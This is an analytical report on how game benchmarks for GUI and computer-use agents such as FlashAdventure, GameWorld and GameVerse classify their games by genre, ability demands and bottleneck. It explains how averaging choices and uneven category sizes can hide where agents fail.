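# Task diversity in GUI-agent benchmarks: differences between and within game genres, and what average scores hide

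## GUI agents, game benchmarks and two kinds of variation

A GUI agent is an AI system that does tasks on a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks, drags and key presses. Many authors call such systems computer-use agents. A graphical user interface (GUI) consists of the windows, buttons and menus of ordinary software. After receiving a goal from a user, the agent repeatedly looks at the interface, decides on a next step and carries it out. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, defines GUI agents by this loop and includes agents that read more than the screen image, such as the HTML code behind a web page. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes a separate class, command-line agents, for those that type commands and read text back. Companies already deploy GUI agents. For example, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use can write documents, handle files and analyse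 data across desktop applications, according to *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (2026).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare agents. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 170 tasks in 34 browser games. Each task has an instruction in plain language, a starting state, a target, and an evaluator, a program that decides whether the agent reached the target. The evaluator reads values such as the score and the character's position directly from the game's memory. Tasks outside games have the same parts but a different final check. *Work Agents* (2026) explains that the desktop benchmark OSWorld uses scripts to inspect the resulting files and application states, while the web benchmark WebArena checks an answer, the page the agent ended on or the state of the site.

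### Why researchers use games

Web pages and office programs look alike, so an agent that has learned where menus usually sit can complete many tasks by relying on that knowledge. Ahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *FlashAdventure* that games remove this advantage, because their layouts are non-standard and it is often unclear what one can click. They offer some evidence: Agent S2, which does well on desktop tasks, came last among the agents they tested on their games, though all of those agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Ouyang and colleagues add that games require an agent to act repeatedly on a changing scene and deal with the consequences of its mistakes, and that browser games need little computing power and are easy to reset. Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) chose small independent games for *PlaySuite* partly to reduce the chance that a model had seen a walkthrough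 in training.

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious case for games. They argue that people design games for other people, and that human games collectively draw on nearly every human skill, from planning to reading other people's intentions. A system that could learn to play all conceivable human games as well as a person would therefore have something like general intelligence. This may be right, but the argument is about all conceivable games, and a benchmark contains only a sample. Ying and colleagues concede that their own 100 games cover only casual digital play. They kept games that a person can reasonably play within a few minutes, and rebuilt them with keyboard-only controls. How well the general argument supports a particular benchmark depends on which games its designers include.

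### Scores and averages

GameWorld and FlashAdventure both report a success rate and a progress score. The success rate is the share of tasks or runs in which the agent reaches the final goal. A progress score gives partial credit for how far a run got. Ouyang and colleagues compute it as

progress = (best score reached − starting score) / (target score − starting score),

and keep the result between 0 and 1. An agent that starts with no coins and collects 12 of the 20 it needs has failed the task with a progress score of 0.6.

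There is also more than one way to average over tasks. Take an invented benchmark with three puzzles and one race:

| Task | Genre | Success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle 1 | Puzzle | Yes | 100% |
| Puzzle 2 | Puzzle | Yes | 100% |
| Puzzle 3 | Puzzle | No | 40% |
| Race | Racing | No | 20% |

The task average, the mean over all tasks, is 50% success and 65% progress. The genre average is the mean of the genre means. The agent averages 67% success and 80% progress on the puzzles, and 0% success and 20% progress on the race, so its genre average is 33% success and 50% progress. If the designer adds two more puzzles and the agent solves both, its task average for success rises from 50% to 67% and its genre average from 33% to 40%, even though the agent has not improved and still fails the race.

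The task average suits a benchmark whose mix of tasks resembles the mix a user will bring, while the genre average suits one that has more games from some genres only because more were available. Published overall scores tend to be task averages. Ouyang and colleagues take the mean over all runs. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) averages scores across 150 tasks derived from missions in the game Grand Theft Auto V. Forty-seven of those tasks consist of aiming a gun at targets in still game images, and they account for nearly a third of the weight in the overall score. The eight flying tasks account for about a twentieth.

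### What "diverse" can mean

Designers who call a benchmark diverse may mean that it has many games, that the games look different, or that they demand different abilities. A task's demand for an ability, such as visual precision or managing money and supplies, is how much of that ability the task requires. Demand differs from overall difficulty because two games can be equally hard for different reasons.

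PlaySuite, with 5,734 games, is the extreme example of a benchmark with many titles. Varghese and colleagues sort the games into nine genres. They used tags from the distribution site itch.io where these existed, and a language model classified the rest from their documentation. The games also vary in art style, camera angle and controls. The authors conclude from the spread of genres that a model cannot succeed with tricks suited to a single genre. This is plausible with thousands of independently made games, but tags and screenshots do not establish it. The collection also has at least one gap that the number of titles does not reveal. The testing software cannot drag the mouse, so the authors removed every game whose controls mention dragging, and the benchmark therefore omits an action that is routine in desktop software.

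AI GameStore has far fewer games but more direct evidence about the abilities they require. Three annotators rated each of the 100 games from 0 to 5 on seven abilities, including memory, planning and social reasoning, and then discussed their disagreements. These ratings are judgements and can be wrong, but they directly estimate how much each game requires each ability.

Nearly every benchmark paper has a table comparing the new benchmark with earlier ones, and the columns mostly hold counts and technical features. Ahn and colleagues list the number of games, whether the agent works from the screen alone, whether the games are free, whether scoring is automatic, whether a run covers a complete story, and the names of the games. Ouyang and colleagues count games, tasks and models and mark which of five features each benchmark has. Varghese and colleagues count games and list the types of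 model each benchmark supports. In the newest of these tables, from November 2026, Chen and colleagues omit the count and compare five features, such as whether the software can generate new training tasks. None of the four tables has a column for what the games require of the agent, even where the paper discusses this elsewhere, as Ouyang and colleagues do when they explain their choice of genres.

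*GameVerse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an exception. Its table has a column for how each benchmark classifies its games, and the paper argues that commercial genres are too coarse to show where an agent gets stuck, since both tic-tac-toe and StarCraft count as strategy games. The table marks FlashAdventure with a cross, meaning no classification. This is harsh, since FlashAdventure sorts its games into five genres and rates each genre on the abilities it requires. Even the game counts are inconsistent across papers. GameVerse lists 10 games for VideoGameBench, an earlier collection, while GameWorld and PlaySuite list 23.

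### FlashAdventure

FlashAdventure consists of 34 adventure games made with Adobe Flash for the web browser. In an adventure game, the player follows a story by exploring places, collecting objects and talking to characters. Ahn and colleagues wanted agents to play a story from start to finish. This is feasible with Flash games, which take about an hour, but impractical with a large commercial game such as Red Dead Redemption 2, which takes more than 30 hours. They were especially interested in the delay between noticing something and having a use for it, which they call the observation-behavior gap. In one Sherlock Holmes game, a human player picked up a duster at step 43 and gave it to the character who needed it at step 464. Ahn and colleagues measured such delays in seven games and found an average of 251 steps.

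FlashAdventure takes its games from the Flashpoint Archive, a library that keeps old Flash games playable. It uses free games from several genres, with clear stages of progress and walkthroughs that people had validated. It leaves out open-ended stories and anything a person could not finish within one to two hours. It also avoids games with strict time limits or rapid action, so its diversity does not include games that require quick reactions. FlashAdventure calls its five groups subgenres because all the games are adventure games, but this report calls them genres.

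| Genre | Games | Share of games | What the player mainly does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery/detective | 11 | 32% | Explores a setting and questions characters for clues |
| Hidden object | 2 | 6% | Finds listed items in a cluttered picture |
| Room escape | 15 | 44% | Solves puzzles to get out of a closed space |
| Visual novel | 4 | 12% | Builds a relationship with a character over a set number of days |
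| Simulation | 2 | 6% | Makes choices that move several quantities, such as wealth and population |

An agent has 1,000 steps per game, where a step is a single action such as a click or a drag. It succeeds if it reaches the end goal within that limit. The progress score is the milestone completion rate, the share of a game's intermediate goals that the agent has achieved when the run ends. To set the milestones, an annotator went through the full walkthrough, listed candidate events and items, and discarded those that a player could do without. Three of the authors then reviewed the lists and dropped any milestone they did not agree on. Crimson Room, for example, has 14 milestones: 13 items to collect and the escape itself. The visual novels and simulations have no such list. Their score is a running value in the game, such as a character's affection for the player, divided by a maximum.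 (The paper's main text gives 27 games with milestones and seven with running scores, but its game-by-game list has 28 and six.)

The two hidden object games are a poor fit for the aim of complete stories. In each, the milestones are the 12 objects in one opening scene, and human players needed only 92 steps on average in one game and 121 in the other.

After each run, an AI judge built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet takes over the game where the agent left it and clicks through the interface to see which milestones the agent has met. In the Sherlock Holmes game, for example, it opens the detective's notebook and counts the suspects. In 11 games it checks the milestones in order and stops at the first one missing, while in the other 23 it can read the total from the game in one pass. Ahn and colleagues compared it with human judges on 300 finished runs, and it gave the right level of completion in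 282. It made no errors in 54 checks of visual novels and simulations but four in 18 checks of hidden object games, so the judge's errors could explain part of any difference in progress scores between those genres.

Thirteen adults who had never played the games provided the human baseline, with three of them playing each game. With no step limit, they finished 97.1% of the plays (99 of 102), taking 1,142 steps and 26 minutes on average. All three failures were in visual novels and simulations. Under the agents' limit of 1,000 steps, the human success rate falls to 51.0%, and nobody finished ten of the games, seven of which are room escapes. People can therefore solve the games, but 51.0% is the fairer comparison for an agent that has to stop at 1,000 steps. Three players per game are too few to support firm conclusions about any single game.

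In appendix A.4 of the paper, Ahn and colleagues defend the diversity of this collection on two grounds, which they call inter-subgenre and intra-subgenre diversity. First, they argue that the five genres are distinct in theme and structure, and they support this with their ratings of the genres. Second, they argue that games with similar stories still differ in structure, so excelling at one does not necessarily mean excelling at the next. They support this with a table of three people's step counts on the same 20 games. More generally, inter-genre variation is a difference between genres in the abilities their games demand or the scores they produce, and intra-genre variation is the same kind of difference between games that share a genre.

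Whether genres differ in what they demand is a separate question from whether games within a genre do. If the genres differ but the games within each are much alike, the 15 room escapes are close to one test repeated 15 times, and a task average gives that test 44% of the weight. If the room escapes differ from one another as much as they differ from detective stories, weighting the genres equally would not solve the problem, because a room-escape average would itself mix unlike games.

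## Rating game genres by the abilities they demand

In *FlashAdventure*, Ahn and colleagues support their claim that the five genres differ by rating each genre Low, Mid or High on five abilities.

| Genre | Social reasoning | Resource management | Lateral thinking | Logical reasoning | Perceptual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery/detective | High | Low | High | High | High |
| Hidden object | Low | Low | Mid | Low | High |
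| Room escape | Low | Low | High | High | High |
| Visual novel | High | High | Low | Mid | Mid |
| Simulation | High | High | Low | High | Mid |

The abilities have no formal definitions, but the examples make their meaning fairly clear. Perceptual precision means picking out the right thing in a picture. Lateral thinking means solving a problem indirectly or in an unexpected way. The heading for social reasoning adds "Conversation with NPC" in brackets; an NPC is a character the game controls. Resource management means using limited time, money or supplies.

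The mystery ratings fit *Sherlock Holmes: The Tea Shop Murder Mystery* well. The player searches rooms for objects such as a gold key, questions people around town until the detective's notebook lists five suspects, and then works out which one is the murderer. At one point the player has to cut a chain with a crab, which requires lateral thinking. There is no money or timetable in the hints that Ahn and colleagues wrote for this game, so a Low for resource management seems right.

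Room escapes have the same ratings except for social reasoning, because the player has nobody to question. In *Computer Office Escape*, the player unlocks a computer by copying a pattern formed by the books on a shelf. Later the player fills a cup at the coffee machine, drinks the coffee, and uses the pattern on the bottom of the cup to open a box.

The hidden object game *Grim Tales: The Legacy Collector's Edition* lists 12 objects at the bottom of the screen, including a bee, a star and a machete, and the player has to find them in the picture above. This takes sharp eyes and hardly any logic. The Mid rating for lateral thinking is harder to understand, since matching names to objects requires little ingenuity. Perhaps the rating describes the whole game, while FlashAdventure scores only the opening scene.

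In the visual novel *Pico Sim Date*, the player has 75 days to win the affection of a girl called Nene and must decide how to spend them. In the simulation *Sort the Court*, the player is a king who answers yes or no to a stream of visitors, and each answer can change the kingdom's wealth, population and happiness. Ahn and colleagues rate simulations higher for logical reasoning because visual novels typically have one main quantity to maximise, while simulations often have several to balance. They rate both genres High for social reasoning, although the king's yes-or-no answers involve much simpler conversation than a detective's exchanges with five suspects.

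### How far apart the genres are

No two rows of the table are identical, but some are close. A simple measure of the distance between two genres is the sum of the absolute differences in their ratings across the five abilities, with Low coded as 0, Mid as 1 and High as 2. This distance can range from 0 for identical ratings to 10 for opposite extremes on every ability.

| | Hidden object | Room escape | Visual novel | Simulation |
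|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery/detective | 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Hidden object | | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Room escape | | | 8 | 7 |
| Visual novel | | | | 1 |

Visual novels and simulations differ by one step on one ability, and mysteries and room escapes differ only in social reasoning. Merging pairs that are at most 2 apart reduces the five genres to about three groups: mysteries with room escapes (26 games), visual novels with simulations (6 games), and hidden object games (2 games). The first group contains over three quarters of the benchmark. Raising the cut-off to 3 adds the hidden object games to the first group, leaving two groups.

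This arithmetic treats ranks as distances. It assumes that the step from Low to Mid is as large as the step from Mid to High, and that a step in perception matters as much as a step in social reasoning. The table justifies neither assumption. The first has little effect on the result, since the three closest pairs stay the same and in the same order wherever Mid is placed between Low and High. The second matters more because it can change the groups. If conversation counted double, mysteries and room escapes would be 4 apart, while room escapes and hidden object games would be 3 apart. Room escapes would then pair with hidden object games, and mysteries would be a group of their own.

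The choice of abilities also matters. The table has no column for memory, even though Ahn and colleagues designed the benchmark around the delay between noticing something and having a use for it. Their measurements of human players allow a guess at the missing ratings. The delay averaged 314 steps in two mystery games, 324 in three room escapes and only 80 in the two hidden object games. Adding memory ratings would therefore probably leave mysteries and room escapes as similar as they are now, and make hidden object games less similar to both. This is a rough guess, since the averages for the three room escapes alone range from 246 to 438 steps.

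Results from COAST, an agent that *FlashAdventure* introduces, support the same conclusion. COAST is built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stores clues in a memory, and looks for places to use them. According to the paper's project page, this approach helps in both mysteries and room escapes, but its results are inconsistent in visual novels because the delays between finding a clue and using it are less pronounced.

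### How evenly the games cover the abilities

A count of genres ignores how many games each one has. The effective number of categories corrects for this. One squares each category's share of the games, adds up the squares, and divides 1 by the total:

effective number = 1 / (sum of squared shares).

The sum of squares is the chance that two games drawn at random from the collection, with replacement, belong to the same category. Five genres of equal size have a sum of 0.2 and an effective number of 5. If nearly all the games belong to one genre, the effective number is close to 1, no matter how many other genres the designer lists.

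For FlashAdventure's five genres, the sum of squared shares is (11² + 2² + 15² + 4² + 2²) / 34², or 0.32, so the effective number of genres is about 3.1. For the three merged groups, the sum is (26² + 2² + 6²) / 34², or 0.62, and the effective number is about 1.6. Doubling the weight of social reasoning changes the grouping and gives an effective number of 2.6. Five is clearly too high, but 1.6 is probably too low, because a murder investigation and a locked room, which are merged into one group, are only similar and not the same kind of game.

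One can also count the games by ability:

| Ability | Genres with a High | Games in those genres | Share of the 34 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual precision | 3 | 28 | 82% |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 28 | 82% |
| Lateral thinking | 2 | 26 | 76% |
| Social reasoning | 3 | 17 | 50% |
| Resource management | 2 | 6 | 18% |

Ahn and colleagues could reply that they never offered the ratings as a measurement. The table is in an appendix on diversity and is meant to show that the collection covers different kinds of game. To show that, the rows must differ and every ability must be rated High somewhere. The rows do differ, and each ability is rated High in at least two genres. Three levels per genre are also about as much detail as a reader can check against short descriptions of the games. Most benchmark papers give a list of titles and a count, so even a rough table of demands is an improvement.

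This is a reasonable defence, but coverage in this sense is easy to achieve. One game would be enough to cover resource management. An agent that cannot manage resources, and so fails all six games that depend on this ability, could still finish the other 28.

Covering an ability also does not guarantee that the benchmark can measure it separately from the others. The six visual novels and simulations are the only games rated High for resource management, the only ones rated Low for lateral thinking, and the only ones rated below High for perception. An agent that does better on these six games than on the rest may be good at managing resources, or it may benefit from the lower demands on lateral thinking and perception. Separating these explanations would require games that combine the demands differently, such as an escape room with a budget. The overlap also affects the distances, because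 three of the five columns split the games into the same two groups and the sum counts all three.

### Where the ratings come from

All of these calculations depend on the ratings, and it is unclear how reliable those are. Ahn and colleagues do not appear to report who assigned them, what criteria the raters used, or whether different raters agreed. The accompanying text gives reasons for fewer than half of the 25 ratings. They were more careful with the milestones and the AI judge, and reported how they checked both. Other teams do report such details about their ratings. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) defined each level and used eight raters in *Orak*, an earlier benchmark that shares three authors with FlashAdventure. Ying and colleagues measured agreement among their three annotators. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, recruited 15 raters from outside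 the author list.

The lack of a rubric matters most where genres have similar ratings. If a second rater gave simulations a Mid for logical reasoning, the simulation row would match the one for visual novels, and the table would describe only four kinds of game. A rater could plausibly do this. The stated reason for the difference is that visual novels have one main quantity to maximise, but a player of *Pico Sim Date* also has to balance earning money at a job, gaining enough intelligence to get promoted, and buying drinks to become more charming. Mysteries and room escapes would match only if a rater moved one rating by two steps or two ratings by one step each, and raters are unlikely to disagree that much over whether room escapes involve conversation.

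A genre rating also has to suit every game in the genre. The mystery/detective genre includes *Saucy Devil Gordon*, in which Gordon wants to become a pirate, and *Dakota Winchester's Adventures*, in which an archaeologist hunts for cursed rubies. Their milestones include picking a coconut, lighting a fire, opening a temple and getting a monkey to eat a banana. None of these is a conversation, although the player may have to talk to someone along the way. The genre's High rating for social reasoning suits the tea shop murder much better than it suits these games. A designer could avoid the problem by rating each game separately, or by grouping games by where agents get stuck, as Zhang and colleagues do in GameVerse.

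### Comparing the ratings with agents' failures

The best available check on the ratings is another table in the same paper. For it, Ahn and colleagues watched three agents play one game from each genre and recorded whether they saw weaknesses in planning, perception, lateral thinking or resource management. The agents were COAST, the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o running in Cradle, a framework that adds separate steps for planning, memory and reflection.

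| Game (genre) | GPT-4o in Cradle | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock Holmes 2 (mystery/detective) | Planning, perception, lateral thinking | Planning, perception, lateral thinking | Planning, perception |
| Grim Tales: The Bride (hidden object) | Planning, perception | Planning | None |
| Camping Room Escape (room escape) | Planning, perception, lateral thinking | Planning, perception, lateral thinking | Planning, perception |
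| Idol Days Sim Date (visual novel) | Resource management | Resource management | Resource management |
| Sort the Court (simulation) | Resource management | Resource management | None |

Perception, lateral thinking and resource management appear in both tables, and every failure of one of these abilities occurred in a genre rated High for it. This suggests that the ratings are not arbitrary, but the evidence is weak because the same team produced both tables, with one game per genre, and reported no check on how it coded the failures.

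*Sherlock Holmes 2* and *Camping Room Escape* have identical failures for all three agents, which fits the short distance between mysteries and room escapes. But the list of weaknesses does not include social reasoning, the only ability on which the ratings separate these two genres, so an agent that questioned witnesses badly would have received the same codes as one that questioned them well. The failures therefore support the idea that the genres share many demands, but they cannot show whether conversation makes them different.

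The ratings have no column for planning. The nearest ability is logical reasoning, but if the two are treated as equivalent, the tables conflict. Two agents planned badly in *Grim Tales: The Bride*, whose genre is rated Low for logic, and none did in *Sort the Court*, whose genre is rated High. Planning was the only weakness recorded for Claude in *Grim Tales*, so perception was apparently not what held it back, even though Ahn and colleagues call hidden object games like this one unique for how heavily they rely on precise visual perception. COAST overcame the planning weakness by using earlier failed attempts to work out where the remaining objects were.

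More generally, failures reveal only some of the abilities a game demands, because a weakness shows up only when the game requires an ability and the agent lacks it. If a game requires excellent perception and the agent has it, the table will not show that requirement. An entry of "None" also does not mean that the agent won. In its single run of *Sort the Court* in the main experiment, COAST ended with a progress score of 95.5% and did not reach the goal.

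Ahn and colleagues use the ratings once to explain a result, not just to show coverage. They ran the five games again, three times each, and COAST reached the goal of *Sort the Court* in two runs, while Claude without COAST reached it in one. They suggest that this reflects stronger social reasoning and resource management, the two abilities on which their ratings place simulations above room escapes. But visual novels are also rated High for both abilities, and in the visual novel *Idol Days Sim Date* neither agent reached the goal in any run. COAST's average progress score in that game was 45%, against 79% for Claude without it. Both scores had a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points across the three runs, so COAST's lower score may be due to chance, but so may its one extra success in *Sort the Court*. If the difference between the two games is real, the ratings cannot explain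 it, because they assign both games the same demands for these abilities.

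## Grouping games by bottleneck instead of genre

A genre label does little to explain why an agent fails at a game. Zhang and colleagues, for example, criticise the label "strategy" for covering both tic-tac-toe and StarCraft. In tic-tac-toe, the player sees the whole board, and nothing changes until someone moves. In StarCraft, the player sees only part of the map while the opponent keeps acting. An agent that loses at StarCraft may plan badly, react too slowly or forget what is off the screen, and the genre label does not distinguish between these causes.

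Two benchmarks from 2026 therefore group games by bottleneck, the ability that most limits how far an agent gets. GameVerse, from March, sorts games by properties that should cause particular kinds of trouble, such as a clock that keeps running. GameWorld, from April, keeps its genres but also assigns each game to a level named after its main bottleneck.

### GameVerse's five categories

GameVerse classifies games on three axes: image structure (grid, 2D or 3D), temporal dynamics (whether the game keeps running while the player thinks), and causal linearity (whether the game follows a fixed path to a single objective or branches towards several). These axes allow twelve combinations, but Zhang and colleagues use only five categories, with three games in each.

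| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov grid (turn-based, whole board visible) | Tic-tac-toe | Baba Is You | 2048 |
| Non-real-time linear | Maze | Angry Birds | Slay the Spire |
| Non-real-time non-linear | Ace Attorney | Civilization VI | Scene Investigators |
| Real-time linear | Snake | Plants vs. Zombies | Forza Horizon 5 |
| Real-time non-linear | Mini Metro | Genshin Impact | Red Dead Redemption 2 |

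Only the grid category groups games by image structure. The other four include games that look very different. Snake, played on a small grid, is in the same category as the photorealistic racing game Forza Horizon 5, and Mini Metro, with its abstract subway map, is in the same category as Red Dead Redemption 2, with its detailed American frontier. For an agent that works from the screen, the games in each pair differ about as much as tic-tac-toe and StarCraft.

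Linearity is hard to apply consistently. In the card game Slay the Spire, the player fights up a tower floor by floor. GameVerse lists the game as linear in its main table but as non-linear in its appendix. It also classifies Civilization VI as open-ended, even though the agent's task is to finish the tutorial.

The difficulty tiers are based on scores from 1 to 5 that each game receives on five factors, such as the complexity of its rules and the reaction time it demands. The tiers compare games only within a category, so "hard" has no fixed meaning across the benchmark. For example, 2048 is labeled hard with an average score of 2.0, while the courtroom game Ace Attorney is labeled easy with 2.8. Mini Metro and Forza Horizon 5 both average 3.6, but Mini Metro is labeled easy and Forza hard.

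Seven models played the games, all of them well behind the best models of late 2026. They played with and without reflection, in which a model studies videos of its own failed attempt and of an expert before trying again. These are the scores out of 100 for Gemini-2.5-Pro without reflection, next to those of people who had never played the games:

| Category | Game | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Human beginners |
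|---|---|---|---|
| Markov grid | Tic-tac-toe | 90.0 | 85.1 |
| Markov grid | Baba Is You | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Markov grid | 2048 | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| Non-real-time linear | Maze | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Non-real-time linear | Angry Birds | 32.7 | 46.4 |
| Non-real-time linear | Slay the Spire | 4.4 | 34.2 |

The model's scores vary by 77 points within the first category and by 96 within the second. Some of this spread is expected, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately put an easy, a medium and a hard game in every category. The spread alone therefore doesn't show that the new categories are at least as varied as genres.

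Scoring scales also add to the gaps between games. The 2048 score is the number of points divided by 20,000, which is roughly what a player has on first making the 2048 tile. Beginners rarely get near that. Relative to beginners, Gemini-2.5-Pro does about equally well on the three grid games, with 106%, 96% and 83% of their scores. On the linear games, it gets 101% of the beginners' score on Maze, 70% on Angry Birds and 13% on Slay the Spire. The grid games therefore belong together more than they appear to from their raw scores, but the linear games do not. The human figures are rough, since only three beginners played Baba Is You and four played Slay the Spire.

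### Models with the same rank

GameVerse summarises each model by its average rank across the 15 games. Without reflection, three models have nearly the same average rank, but their scores on individual games differ widely.

| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Slay the Spire | 4.4 | 2.0 | 39.6 |
| Civilization VI | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.2 |
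| Snake | 24.2 | 20.4 | 7.2 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 33.4 | 51.1 | 26.1 |

Some of these differences are noise. Gemini-2.5-Pro's standard deviation on Snake is 30.1, larger than its mean, so its small lead over Gemini-2.5-Flash isn't meaningful. Seed-1.8's lead on Slay the Spire is much too large to dismiss as noise, even with few attempts per model. Seed-1.8 reached floor 20 of 51 on average, while Gemini-2.5-Flash never got past the first.

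Real-time games fit this pattern. Seed-1.8, a model from ByteDance, leads in both turn-based games and comes last in both real-time ones. In Snake, the snake keeps moving if the model has not answered within ten seconds, and Seed-1.8 often needed more than twenty. When Zhang and colleagues paused the game while the model responded, its average rose from 0.75 pieces of food to 9.00, the best result of the four models they tested this way. GPT-4o collected no food in either condition because it could not locate the food relative to the snake. Snake is therefore mainly a test of speed for Seed-1.8 and of spatial perception for GPT-4o.

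Scores also depend on how the model controls the game. The experimenters tested two kinds of control in four of the games. With GUI control, the model produces mouse and keyboard actions, such as dragging a bird back on its slingshot. With semantic control, it states the move, such as the angle and power of the shot, and the software carries it out. Four models averaged 33.5 with GUI control and 50.5 with semantic control. The gap was about 6 points in tic-tac-toe, 16 in Plants vs. Zombies, 17 in Slay the Spire and 30 in Angry Birds. Part of the gap may be due to semantic control being more forgiving. Random moves in Angry Birds scored 7.4 with semantic control and zero with GUI control.

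Semantic control changes what the earlier Slay the Spire comparison means. GameVerse lists the game as a test of long-term resource management and combining cards well, but Gemini-2.5-Pro's main problem was dragging the right card onto the right monster. With semantic control instead of the mouse, it climbed almost 20 floors on average, up from two, and its score rose from 4.4 to 37.6, close to the 39.6 that Seed-1.8 achieved with the mouse. Qwen3-VL-8B, which was trained on GUI tasks, reached the sixth floor with either kind of control, so the mouse wasn't what stopped it. In Civilization VI, Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute both Gemini models' scores of zero to basic interface problems, such as failing to click the tutorial's pop-up buttons, which have little to do with grand strategy.

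They also sorted the failures of one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, into errors of perception, reasoning, execution and latency (acting too late). Perception errors rose from 16.7% of failures in games with abstract grids to 39.8% in games with detailed 3D scenes. This suggests that image structure matters, although the categories mostly don't separate games by it, apart from distinguishing grid games from the rest. Reasoning and execution errors each made up more than 15% of failures in every category, so none of the five categories isolates a single bottleneck, at least for this model.

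When every model fails early in a game, the scores cannot distinguish between bottlenecks. In Genshin Impact, an open-world adventure, all seven models completed only one of the seven milestones, following the opening instructions on how to move.

### GameWorld's five levels

GameWorld sorts its 34 browser games into five genres, which Ouyang and colleagues chose to cover distinct abilities. Runners and arcade games call for fast reactions, platformers for precise movement, puzzles for planning, and simulations for juggling several goals. All the same, they argue that a genre average cannot tell whether an agent failed because of poor control, poor reactions, poor navigation or poor long-term reasoning. They therefore regrouped the games into what they call a curriculum of five levels:

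1. Basic control and timing: doing one simple thing at the right moment, with little planning.
2. Reactive control: responding again and again to a scene that keeps changing.
3. Spatial navigation: finding and following a path through a 2D or 3D layout.
4. Symbolic reasoning and strategy: planning under explicit rules, usually on a board.
5. Open-world coordination and management: combining movement, interaction and several subgoals.

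The next table shows where the games of each genre ended up.

| Genre | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner (8) | | Boxel Rebound, Chrome Dino, Cubefield, Edge Surf, Flappy Bird, NS-Shaft, Run 3, Temple Run 2 | | | |
| Platformer (8) | | Doodle Jump, GeoDash, Restless Wing Syndrome, Vex 3 | Another Gentleman's Adventure, Captain Callisto, Mario Game, OvO | | |
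| Arcade (7) | Breakout, Core Ball | | Google Snake, Pac-Man, Rocket League 2D, World's Hardest Game 1 and 2 | | |
| Puzzle (7) | Stack | | Astray | 2048, Hextris, Minesweeper, Tetris, Wordle | |
| Simulation (4) | | | Wolfenstein 3D | | Fireboy and Watergirl, Minecraft Clone, Monkey Mart |

When games are grouped by bottleneck, runners are the only genre that stays together. Several of the moves are clear improvements. Stack is labeled a puzzle, but the player drops moving blocks at the right moment, which is closer to Breakout than to Wordle. Astray is a labyrinth, and Wolfenstein 3D is a shooter set in a maze, which has little in common with running a shop in Monkey Mart. The platformers split in half. GeoDash, for example, works like a runner because the character moves forward automatically and the player times the jumps.

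Still, the genres already provided much of this information. Someone who guessed that each game had the most common level in its genre would be right for at least 25 of the 34 games. All the symbolic games are puzzle games, and all the open-world games are simulation games.

GameWorld is also less balanced by level than by genre. Levels 2 and 3 contain 23 of the 34 games. The effective number of categories, which accounts for their unequal sizes, is 4.8 for the genres and 3.8 for the levels.

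Ouyang and colleagues then compared average progress by level. They tested agents that control the mouse and keyboard directly and agents that choose from a list of named actions. Both kinds made the most progress at levels 4 and 2 and much less at levels 1 and 5. The researchers conclude that the models are relatively good at strategy and reacting, but weak at basic timing and long, open-ended tasks. The genre averages could not have shown the weakness in timing, because the three level 1 games are split between the arcade and puzzle genres.

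Strangely, however, the agents did better at reactive control than at basic control, which one would expect to come first in a curriculum. One possible reason is that progress depends on the target the designers set for each task. With only three games at level 1, a few demanding targets could pull the average down.

Another reason is that GameWorld normally pauses the game while the model thinks. Ouyang and colleagues describe level 2 as a test of how sensitive an agent is to delay, but pausing removes the delay. High progress on Temple Run 2 in this setting means the agent often picks a good move from a frozen picture, not that it reacts quickly.

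The profile is also out of date. It is based on models from 2025 and early 2026, the best of which completed 21.2% of the tasks. In November 2026, *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 84.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol with the game paused. The model ran in a harness called VISTA, software that controls what a model sees and remembers and how its output becomes actions. Small models have improved too. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on recorded play from other browser games, which raised its average progress on GameWorld from 30.0% to 53.1%. The best model in April had reached 41.9%, though with a different harness. Neither result establishes which levels are hardest for the newer agents.

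### Who assigns the bottleneck

In both benchmarks, the designers assigned the games to groups themselves. Ouyang and colleagues define each level, but they do not appear to report who placed the games or whether a second person would have placed them the same way. Judging by their descriptions, some games could just as reasonably have been swapped. For example, they place Vex 3 at the reactive level and describe it as a precision platformer with checkpoints, traps and accurate movement. They place OvO at the navigation level and describe it as a fast platformer with traps, wall interactions and jump timing.

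A more basic problem is that GameWorld gives each game only one level, even if the game has several bottlenecks. Wolfenstein 3D requires the player to find a way through a maze, spot enemies and survive fights, but its level covers only navigation. The World's Hardest Game also counts as navigation, although players spend much of their time dodging moving enemies. Even level 1, which should be the simplest, covers several weaknesses. According to Ouyang and colleagues, an agent may fail there because it misreads the picture, cannot turn a decision into a valid action, or misjudges the timing.

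A designer can avoid having to choose a single label for each game by giving it several. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, also argue that full games combine so many capabilities that a failure does not show which one was missing. They used AI agents to build 100 small games, and other AI agents then labelled each game with the capabilities it requires. By these labels, 31% of the games require 3D visual understanding, 52% require exploring an unfamiliar interface, 96% require reasoning and planning, and all of them require temporal reasoning. Several labels describe a game more fully than one, but they still don't identify which requirement stopped the agent, and a label that applies to nearly every game cannot explain why an agent passes one and fails another.

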